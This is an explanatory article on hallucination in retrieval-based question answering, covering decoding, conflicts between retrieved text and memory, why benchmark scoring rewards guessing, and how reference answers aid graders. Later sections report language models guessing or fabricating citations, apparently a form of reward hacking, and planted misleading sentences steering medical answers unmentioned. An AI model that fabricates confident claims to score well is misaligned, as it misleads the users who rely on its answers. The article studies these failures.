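# Hallucination in retrieval-based generative question answering, and the use of reference answers to catch it during annotation

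## What is retrieval-based generative question answering, and what counts as a hallucination in it?

Retrieval-based generative question answering is a method for answering questions in ordinary language. The system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then writes an answer from what the search found. Engineers often call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Voice assistants, research tools and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results page use it.

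The model writes its own sentences, so it can make claims that are not in the documents, and some of these claims are false. Researchers call this hallucination, but they have never fully agreed on what the term covers.

### From question to answer

Hsu, Lind and colleagues (2021) described GenQA, an early system of this kind, in *Answer Generation for Retrieval-based Question Answering Systems*. They built it at Amazon Alexa, the group behind Amazon's voice assistant.

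A search engine takes the question and fetches documents. For one of their test sets, Hsu and colleagues fetched 500 pages per question from an index of more than 100 million. A second program, the selector, then estimates the probability *p*(*q*, *c*) that each sentence *c* in those documents is a good answer to the question *q*. Older systems stopped there and returned the sentence with the highest probability.

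GenQA keeps the five best sentences, joins them to the question, and cuts the combined text to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It passes this text to the generator, a sequence-to-sequence model, which is a neural network that turns one string of text into another. The generator produces a new answer token by token, a process called decoding. The answer is usually one short sentence. In their most successful versions, Hsu and colleagues trained the generator on 182,000 queries from the Bing search engine, each with ten passages and an answer written by a person.

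Their main example is the question "How a water pump works?" The selector chose five sentences. Its first choice was "A small, electrically powered pump," and its second described a large pump at a German waterworks. The third defined a pump as a device that moves fluids, or sometimes slurries, by mechanical action, and the last two covered types of pump and their energy use. From these, the generator wrote, "A water pump is a device that moves fluids by mechanical action."

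A system that only quotes its top-ranked sentence would have returned the one about the small electric pump, which doesn't answer the question. GenQA found the useful material in the third-ranked sentence. It also turned a sentence about pumps in general into one about water pumps, which is harmless here but is something no quoting system does. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the model can draw on common knowledge from its training to connect water with fluids.

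Today's generators are much larger and can read far more text. *Traverse* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, cites a DeepSeek report on contexts of a million tokens, roughly two thousand times GenQA's limit. Many systems also search several times for one question, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes research agents that plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize in a loop.

### Why developers generate instead of quoting

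Quoted sentences make awkward answers. When Hsu and colleagues asked in what year Isaac Newton died, the quoting system returned a sentence with his full dates of birth and death and his profession. The generative system, GenQA, replied "Isaac Newton died in 1727." Its answers averaged 14 tokens, against 30 to 40 for the quoted sentences, and this brevity is the main reason to use generation in a voice assistant. Generation can also produce a correct answer when the top-ranked sentence is useless, because the generator usually has a good sentence elsewhere in its input. On two public test sets, the top five sentences included at least one good one for 99.2% and 87.9% of questions. Human graders marked over 20 percentage points more of GenQA's answers as correct than of the quoted sentences.

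Generating an answer instead of quoting one introduces a new kind of error. A quotation can be irrelevant, misleading out of context, or false in the original, but a reader can check its source, whereas a generated sentence may have no source. According to Hsu and colleagues, the generator can draw on the question, any fragment of the retrieved text, the model's vocabulary, and the knowledge stored in its parameters (the numbers set by training), so its answer isn't confined to the retrieved text. In their early tests, one generator, BART, tended to copy input passages whole, while another, based on the T5 model, composed new text from several sentences and was more likely to hallucinate. They report that they could "largely eliminate" the hallucination by adjusting the T5-based model's settings, but could not get BART to stop copying.

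Later systems can still hallucinate despite using retrieval. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools, contrary to their vendors' claims.

Some developers have therefore gone back to quoting. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) present a system that searches more than 114,000 computational linguistics papers and returns only word-for-word extracts. They argue that users cannot trust a generated answer until someone has checked it independently, and that in medicine, law or finance this defeats the purpose of having the system. They call their answers "hallucination-free" in the subtitle, which is fair in that the system quotes text rather than generating it, but choosing the right words to quote remains hard. On 100 hand-labelled query-passage pairs, their best model scored 53.6 out of 100 on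 a measure that combines how much of the extract was relevant with how much of the relevant text it included.

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), 31 crowd workers rated answers that ranged from plain extracts to free composition, across 480 queries. They found the freer answers more fluent and more useful, but needed up to three times as long to check a cited sentence. Paraphrasing a quotation alone added over 40% to the checking time. In answers from Google's Gemini, only 15.0% of the sentences that needed citations had citations that fully supported them. The workers did not have to know whether an answer was true, so their usefulness scores reflect their impressions.

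### False statements and unsupported statements

The word "hallucination" came into computing through image processing, where it once had a positive sense, such as filling in the missing part of a picture. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the most common definition for text: generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They distinguish output that contradicts the source from output that the source neither confirms nor contradicts, and note that the latter can be true. They found no standard definition for generative question answering, where much of the work measured answers against world knowledge instead of a supplied text.

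Two separate faults are therefore in play. A factual error is a statement that is false of the world, whatever the retrieved passages contain. An unsupported statement is one that the retrieved passages do not back, whether or not it is true. "Hallucination" can mean either, and the two combine freely:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The passages support it** | The passage gives Newton's dates as 1642–1727. The answer: Newton died in 1727. | The passage has a misprint and gives the year as 1772. The answer: Newton died in 1772. |
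| **The passages do not support it** | The passage gives only Newton's dates and profession. The answer adds that he was born in Lincolnshire. | The passage gives the birth date of Pope Gregory XIV. The answer assigns that date to Gregory of Tours. |

The misprint and the Lincolnshire detail are invented, but the Gregory error is real. In *Cross-Lingual Open-Domain Question Answering with Answer Sentence Generation*, Muller, Soldaini and colleagues (2021) extended GenQA to several languages and asked it, in Japanese, when Gregory of Tours was born. The top-ranked sentence was about a pope born on February 11, 1535. One version of the system gave that date for Gregory of Tours, about a thousand years too late. Another version, which could use sentences in other languages, put his birth in 538.

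The misprint is the awkward case because the generator copied its source faithfully, as its designers wanted, but the user still gets a wrong date. Anyone who checks the answer against the passage will approve it.

True but unsupported answers can be common. According to Search Engine Land, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* with questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers over 4,326 searches rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of those correct answers that readers could not verify through the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. True answers without full support therefore rose from about 31% of all answers to about 51%. The exact figures call for some caution, because Oumi used automatic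 judges for both correctness and support, and Google says the study has "serious holes". Still, a single "hallucination rate" for AI Overviews would have hidden that correctness rose while support fell.

The same sentence can be a hallucination under one standard but not the other. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone reporting hallucinations should first state what counts as the truth, what information the model had access to, and which source takes precedence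 when sources conflict.

Their worked example for retrieval-based systems lets the retrieved documents override the model's memory and assumes that those documents are correct. This rule is workable for a benchmark, but it excludes the misprint case, and a live search engine doesn't guarantee that the documents it returns are correct.

### Passages, references and the people who grade

A retrieved passage is text that the search step found and gave to the generator. It may be irrelevant or wrong. A gold passage is one that people have confirmed contains the answer. Researchers use gold passages to test how a generator performs when the search succeeds. In Muller and colleagues' English tests, one model reached 68.5% accuracy with gold passages and 43.6% with retrieved ones. Poor search therefore explains much of the error, but nearly a third of the judgments were still negative with gold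 passages.

A reference answer is an answer chosen in advance as correct, which graders compare with what the system wrote. To obtain references, Muller and colleagues showed a crowd worker a question with its gold passage and asked for a complete sentence that would make sense on its own. Five more workers then judged whether the sentence was correct, complete and self-contained. The sentence was kept only if at least three of the five approved it on each criterion.

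Comparing an answer with a reference answer tests whether it is true, to the extent that the reference is right, but not whether the retrieved passages support it. If the reference gives 1727, a grader will accept "Newton died in 1727" whether the generator took the year from a passage or from memory, and will reject 1772 even if the generator copied it correctly from a passage. To judge support, the grader would also need the retrieved passages.

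The graders are called annotators, and what they judge under the name "accuracy" varies. Hsu and colleagues used Amazon employees from outside the research group, who did not know which system had written which answer. An answer passed if it was factually correct, sounded natural and needed no further information to be understood. Because a single label covered all three criteria, a true but clumsy sentence failed, so some of GenQA's lead over quotation may come from style rather than factual correctness.

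Muller and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers saw each answer alongside the reference and voted on whether the answer was correct. The system's accuracy was the share of favourable votes. The pay was ten cents a judgement, based on an estimate of two and a half judgements a minute. That allows 24 seconds for each answer, hardly enough to look anything up, so in practice workers have to rely on the reference for knowledge they lack.

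More recent instructions are stricter about truth and do not cover style. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied models that answered without retrieved passages. They asked annotators to check every specific claim in an answer against the reference, and to consult Wikipedia or the web if the reference did not settle the matter. A single false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. If the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", then "Lyon" is a hallucination, and so is "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. "Paris, the capital of France" is acceptable, although the reference does not contain the extra phrase. "I am not sure" is unhelpful, but it is not labeled a hallucination because it asserts nothing false. It would presumably have failed under the rules that Hsu and colleagues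 used.

Muller and colleagues relied heavily on reference answers to catch false answers, but they did not address hallucination in the model itself. They found that annotators agreed with one another far more often when they had a reference. Someone who asks the finished system a question has no reference answer to compare, so it is unclear whether catching hallucinations during evaluation reduces the risk to that person or only measures it.

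## How does the system come to state something false while it generates an answer?

Muller and colleagues mention "model hallucinations that are produced during decoding" in a statement on possible harms. Decoding does not check whether the answer is true, so it produces false statements in the same way as true ones.

### Choosing the words

The generator takes the question *q*, the retrieved text *C* and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer, with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

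*p*(*y* | *q*, *C*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *q*, *C*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *q*, *C*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *q*, *C*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so no program can score them all, and developers use shortcuts. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. Beam search extends a few partial answers at each step and keeps the ones with the highest products of token probabilities. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get different answers.

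Suppose the passages say that work on the (invented) Harlow Bridge began in 1931 and the bridge opened to traffic in 1934. A user asks when it opened. The generator has written "The Harlow Bridge opened" and now gives "in" a probability of 0.6 and "to traffic in" a probability of 0.4. For simplicity, each of these continuations and each year counts as one token.

| Continuation | Wording | Year, given the wording | Product |
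|---|---|---|---|
| in 1931 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| in 1934 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| to traffic in 1934 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| to traffic in 1931 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Other years share the remaining 0.10. Greedy decoding picks "in" and then "1931", which is false. Beam search with two partial answers compares both wordings but also returns 1931, because that sentence has the largest product, 0.30. Both methods miss the true year, even though its two sentences have a combined probability of 0.52, against 0.38 for the two with 1931, because that probability is split between two wordings. If the 0.7 were 0.8, beam search would find the true sentence (0.32), but greedy decoding would not. Sampling would give the true year, 1934, in 52% of runs, 1931 in 38% and some other year in 10%.

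The formula has no term for whether the year is correct, or even for whether it matches the passage. The passage affects the answer only by changing the probabilities. These probabilities do carry some information about truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable users find a model, cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In a calibrated model, answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time, but decoding cannot identify the other 30%, which are wrong.

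Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject the idea that the word-by-word procedure itself is to blame. Any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product like the one above, and people also produce one word at a time. If the most probable complete answer is false, even a perfect search for the most probable answer will return it.

### A fact attached to the wrong subject

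The Gregory of Tours error shows how a system can produce a false sentence by wrongly combining correct details. The answer took its subject from the question and paired it with a date of birth that matches the one the top-ranked sentence gave for Pope Gregory XIV.

Both men have the same name in Japanese apart from "of Tours" and "XIV", and the date appeared where biographies usually give a date of birth. These similarities probably made the date easy to transfer, although this is an inference from the output alone. The search step had already failed. According to Muller and colleagues, the ranking did not include the right information in the sentences passed to the generator. Only the version of the system that could draw on other languages found it.

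A misleading top sentence doesn't always cause this error. For a Bengali question about Justin Bieber's date of birth, the top-ranked sentence was about Matthew Hayden, an Australian cricketer born on October 29, 1971. The generator still gave Bieber's correct date, March 1, 1994. The date may have come from a lower-ranked sentence or from the generator's training text, where Bieber presumably appears far more often than a sixth-century bishop.

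Developers cannot simply forbid this kind of transfer. GenQA did much the same thing when it turned a sentence about pumps in general into one about water pumps, and it produced a good answer.

### When memory and passage disagree

A generator also holds facts from its training, and these can be out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with older training data may still name Argentina as champions, even when given a passage about the final.

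To study such conflicts, Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, a false statement followed by a question about it. For example, they wrote "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They tested capitals, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, and five other kinds of fact. The models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time on average, from 7% for the founders and headquarters of companies to 58% for official languages. Larger models tended to rely more on memory.

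Part of the smaller models' tendency to follow the prompt came from having no memorised answer that could compete with the one in the prompt. When the prompt contained no conflicting statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author for 0% of the books.

The balance between memory and prompt was also unstable:

- **Further training** (post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) lowered the use of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.
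- **Phrasing** had an even larger effect. Changing only the form of the question, for example to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", moved the rate by up to 95 points in one model.
- **A fuller passage** made every model more likely to give the answer in the prompt. When about 120 tokens of fluent text elaborated the false claim, the probability of that answer rose by a median of 0.19.

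The last result is the most relevant to retrieval, because retrieved text is usually fluent and detailed. The other two results vary widely, so a developer cannot test a generator on one style of question and assume it will treat passages the same way on other styles.

Researchers have also looked inside the model, which processes text through a stack of layers. The logit lens is a method that shows which token the model would favour if processing stopped after a given layer. Fouilhé and colleagues applied it to the questions about capitals and found that, in every model family, the memorised answer and the answer in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Other work looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads seemed to promote the memorised answer and others the answer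 in the prompt. But Li and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is not a dependable way to make a model follow its passages.

A conflict between the passage and the model's memorised knowledge also matters more for some tasks than others. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that it has little effect on tasks that need little knowledge but substantially harms performance on knowledge-intensive ones. Repeating the passage to strengthen its influence could help, but it made answers worse where the memorised knowledge was right.

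The opposite error, in which false text overrides correct knowledge, can be just as serious. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or asserted without evidence that the option was correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time after the fabricated evidence and 49% after the bare assertion. A much smaller open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, chose it 63% and 73% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 20% with the evidence and 13% with the assertion.

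The models gave some sources less weight than others. A bare assertion shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 71 points when it was attributed to a named authority, but by only 4 when it came from a patient. In the part of the test where Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether responses mentioned the assertion, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible responses did not, so readers would often have had no warning. The assertions were planted, not retrieved by a search, but a retrieved page can contain the same sort of claim. Decoding methods that favour the passage over the model's memory would fix the World Cup error but make errors of this kind worse.

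### When the passages lack the answer

Retrieved passages often discuss the right subject without giving the fact the user wants. The generator still has to write something, and unless an answer like "I don't know" has a high probability, it will write a specific claim that the passages don't support.

Muller and colleagues did not design their system for this case. They list unanswerable questions as a limitation and suggest a "no-answer setting" as future work. They also tested a model that had no passages and had to answer from memory. On questions from Bing users, it reached 21.0% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the system with English passages. Filling gaps from memory therefore produced a true answer about one time in five, though no passage supported it, and the graders did not accept the other answers.

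Kalai and colleagues give an example that involves no search. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn. The different answers suggest that the model had no particular date in memory and was drawing from many possible ones.

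A finding from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may partly explain these false statements. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), the model that Anthropic studied has an internal circuit that produces "I don't know" by default, and a signal for familiar names turns this circuit off. The signal can fire even when the model lacks the requested fact, and the model then starts to make something up. Retrieval could aggravate the problem, since passages repeat the name but may not supply the fact, but this is conjecture. Training on answers that go beyond their passages can also teach a generator to make things up.

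### Building on an earlier error

Every token the generator writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Once it has written that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1931, the probabilities of all later tokens depend on that year. It might add that this made the bridge the oldest on its river, a claim it would have been less likely to make after writing 1934.

Researchers call this snowballing. Kalai and colleagues mention it in their review of known causes, together with exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model usually trains by predicting the next token of text that someone else wrote, but in use has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

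The medical study offers more direct evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, from the 14-billion-parameter model. In each trace, the model had reached the wrong answer promoted by a misleading sentence without mentioning that sentence. They cut the traces at four-sentence intervals, placed each opening portion under the original question with the misleading sentence removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining tendency toward the wrong answer had to come from the model's own earlier text.

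That pull was strong. In traces that began with fabricated evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35% of the way through, compared with about 72% in traces that began with a bare assertion. Linzmayer and Elhadad chose traces that had already ended in the wrong answer and had no matched set of clean traces, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens. It does show that a model's own words can sustain an error after its original cause is gone.

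Earlier text can also prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered either "two" or "three". DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. GenQA's answers were short, so earlier text had little chance to cause or prevent errors, but it can do both in systems that reason at length.

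### How much of the error comes from search?

Muller and colleagues ran their generators twice, once with gold passages and once with sentences from their own search and ranking steps. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the models that worked in a single language:

| Language | Gold passages | Retrieved sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 77.1 | 68.4 | 8.7 |
| Bengali | 82.0 | 67.4 | 14.6 |
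| English | 68.5 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| Japanese | 72.3 | 64.3 | 8.0 |
| Russian | 82.6 | 61.3 | 21.3 |

In English, search and ranking account for about 25 of the 56 points that the full system lost. The remaining failures occurred even though the generator had the right passage. The languages are not directly comparable because the questions differ in difficulty.

Subtracting these accuracies from 100 does not give hallucination rates, because an answer can also fail by being irrelevant or garbled without inventing anything. The errors attributed to search can also include hallucinations. In the Gregory of Tours case, the generator would probably have given the right date if it had received the right passage, so the comparison counts the case as a search error. Bad search created the opportunity for the error, but the generator wrote a false date instead of declining to answer.

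The split is also imperfect in the other direction. The search step placed the gold document among its first hundred results for only 57.0% of the Japanese questions, yet the system answered 64.3% correctly, so some correct answers must have come from other documents or from memory.

In a separate test, the English passages were machine-translated into Arabic, Japanese or Korean, which left their content roughly the same. Accuracy on the Bing questions fell from 77.9% to 31.4%. Poor translation may explain some of the drop, but search cannot, because the passages were the same. The generator was evidently bad at using information it had.

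All these figures come from mT5 base, a small model by current standards. They help separate the two sources of error, but they are weak evidence of how often a 2026 system goes wrong.

### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part statistical explanation for why a generator without the answer tends to guess. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, makes some errors unavoidable. The usual way of scoring models then gives developers little reason to remove them.

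The first part builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which dealt with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn the rules of spelling and apply them to words it has rarely seen, but it cannot infer a birthday that is missing from the training text.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| as their sizes. The test for the simpler task contains half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors, drawn at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. They prove that

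error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *δ* measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

Half of the test's examples are valid and half are errors, so twice its error rate equals the share of errors that the model places above the threshold plus the share of valid text that it places below. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so the first share cannot be larger than the model's probability of writing one of those errors. The model must put a probability equal to the second share, give or take *δ*, below the threshold. Valid statements there can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, since each has a probability of no more than 1/|*E*|, and the rest falls on errors.

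For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. Pretraining also tends to make *δ* small, because if *δ* were large, the model could improve on its training objective just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but pretraining would penalize it for matching the training text so poorly.

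So, as a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others do not appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which reduce the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 18% with a hundred million training examples and perfect calibration.

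The theorem assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect real text to lead to more false statements. The theorem also concerns what a model can reproduce from training. In a retrieval-based system, a passage can supply a birthday that the model never saw in training, so this part of the argument applies mainly when the passages don't contain the answer.

### Why scoring rewards guesses

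Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring works against using post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstention, and the tenth gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and an admission of ignorance has none.

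The same post compares two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA benchmark:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order, with gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring 20.7 per hundred questions and o4-mini 20.25.

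Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, which doesn't fit their formula.) If the generator's probabilities are calibrated in the Harlow Bridge example, its best candidate, 1934, has a 52% chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, that answer scores 0.52 points on average and abstaining scores 0. With the 3-point penalty, the same answer averages 0.52 − 0.48 × 3 = −0.92, so the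 generator should abstain. If *t* were 0.5, the penalty would be 1 point and the answer would average 0.04, so the generator should give it.

Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails to produce a confident answer. Muller and colleagues also graded answers as right or wrong, with no separate credit for declining to answer.

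A version of the paper has since appeared in *Nature*, in April 2026 according to the online explainer *Why it makes things up*. The paper's new title, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, emphasizes scoring. Georgia Tech's announcement uses the same title.

### Disputes about the cause

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation and blame the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They argue that a transformer represents associations between tokens and has no access to the world, so it cannot detect when it has run out of facts. Because it must always produce a continuation, they say, better scoring would change only the style of what it makes up. Their evidence is their own Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of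 facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

The experiment shows that an outside check can work, but not that it is the only thing that can, and such an oracle is useful only where someone has already compiled the facts. The claim that a transformer cannot decline is also weak, because "I don't know" is a continuation too. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection and call abstention just another learned pattern, with no knowledge behind it. But the SimpleQA figures suggest that the pattern is useful. The newer model declined to answer half of the questions, yet its accuracy was only two points lower than o4-mini's. If the two models have roughly the same knowledge, the newer one must have declined mostly where it would have been wrong, since random abstention would have cut its accuracy by about half.

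Another objection is that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no such model can match a computable "ground truth" on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample: a program with a database of questions and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the ground truth as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues accept an admission of ignorance as valid. The second definition is more sensible for someone using a question-answering system, since a refusal misleads nobody.

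*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, which seems the most plausible. It attributes some hallucination to basic limits and imperfect data, and treats scoring as something that amplifies it. It adds that the people whose ratings guide post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so benchmarks are not the only source of pressure to guess.

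The strength of that pressure remains an empirical question. Vempala described the 2025 paper as "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, has since tested a related idea with 900 questions and twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Explicitly requesting citations also raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in raw ones. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

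All of this fits the view that training rewards the appearance of a good answer. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that the increase would be concentrated where fabrication is most tempting, and the results did not show this. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting that pattern with twelve models. Adding three more models raised the chance to 83%, and the pattern still did not appear. The results could also come from models learning to follow instructions, since such a model will supply citations on request, real or not. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

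## What changes when annotators are shown a reference answer?

Annotators who grade a system's answers usually see only the finished text. Muller and colleagues also gave their annotators a reference answer, and tested its effect in a small experiment. Annotators agreed with one another far more often when they had the reference, but the experiment did not measure whether they were also right more often. The case for references therefore rests partly on other studies, in which people without a reference often accepted false answers.

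### Two ways to grade the same sentence

Suppose a system answers, "Gregory of Tours was born on February 11, 1535." Without a reference answer, an annotator who knows that Gregory was a sixth-century bishop can reject this at once. Other annotators have to find a page about him and check the answer against it, or else guess. Two careful annotators can reach different verdicts because they found different pages, and a hurried one may judge the answer by whether it sounds right.

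If the annotator also has a reference answer saying Gregory was born in 538, they only have to compare two sentences, and they don't need to search or know anything about Gregory.

Annotators with a reference answer still have to use some judgment, especially when the answer is more than a date or a name. For the question "What do pallid sturgeons eat?", the reference is "Pallid sturgeons eat various species of insects and fish depending on the seasons." An annotator has to decide whether "They eat small fish" is complete enough, but can do so without knowing anything about sturgeons.

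### Why a false answer looks like a true one

A language model generates true and false statements by the same steps, so both are equally fluent. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) gives an example in which the model Falcon-7B had to complete the sentence "Tsar Peter I was born in". It continued with "1984" and a degree from the University of Rijeka in 2007. The grammar and tone are normal, so readers notice the error only because they know that Russia had no tsar in 1984.

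Another of their examples is harder to catch. When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, the larger Falcon-40B named Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace. Bruce is a Scottish hero of the right period, so the answer will satisfy anyone who doesn't already know the fact. Snyder and colleagues found traces of such errors inside the models, but an annotator who reads only the text can't see them. For instance, the probabilities for the first token tended to be more spread out before a hallucination.

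### How often people accept wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had few ways to check an answer. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each problem. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

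The 25 participants who saw only the question and the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Overall, 53.8% of their verdicts were correct, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The results also varied with what people knew. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem, and wrote it down before seeing the AI's, judged correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they could not solve it. The groups were small and self-selected, but the gap is what one would expect if people judge better when they have a correct answer to compare against, whether they are shown it or already know it.

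Explanations are a poor substitute for reference answers. When Palod and colleagues added a generated explanation arguing for the AI's answer, acceptance of right answers rose to 74.0%, but acceptance of wrong answers also rose, to 58.0%.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared explanations with retrieved text in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowd workers, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge whether claims were true or false. Players of a game had written the claims to fool others. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some also saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly.

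| What the workers saw | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 35% |

Workers took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than with no help at all. Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy on those claims only to 43%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Workers who recognized a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, a clue that better-written explanations would presumably remove.

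Both studies also gave people fluent arguments for and against the answer, so those who didn't know the fact had to choose between them. This reduced misses to 46.9% in the exam study. In the fact-checking study, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where ChatGPT was right.

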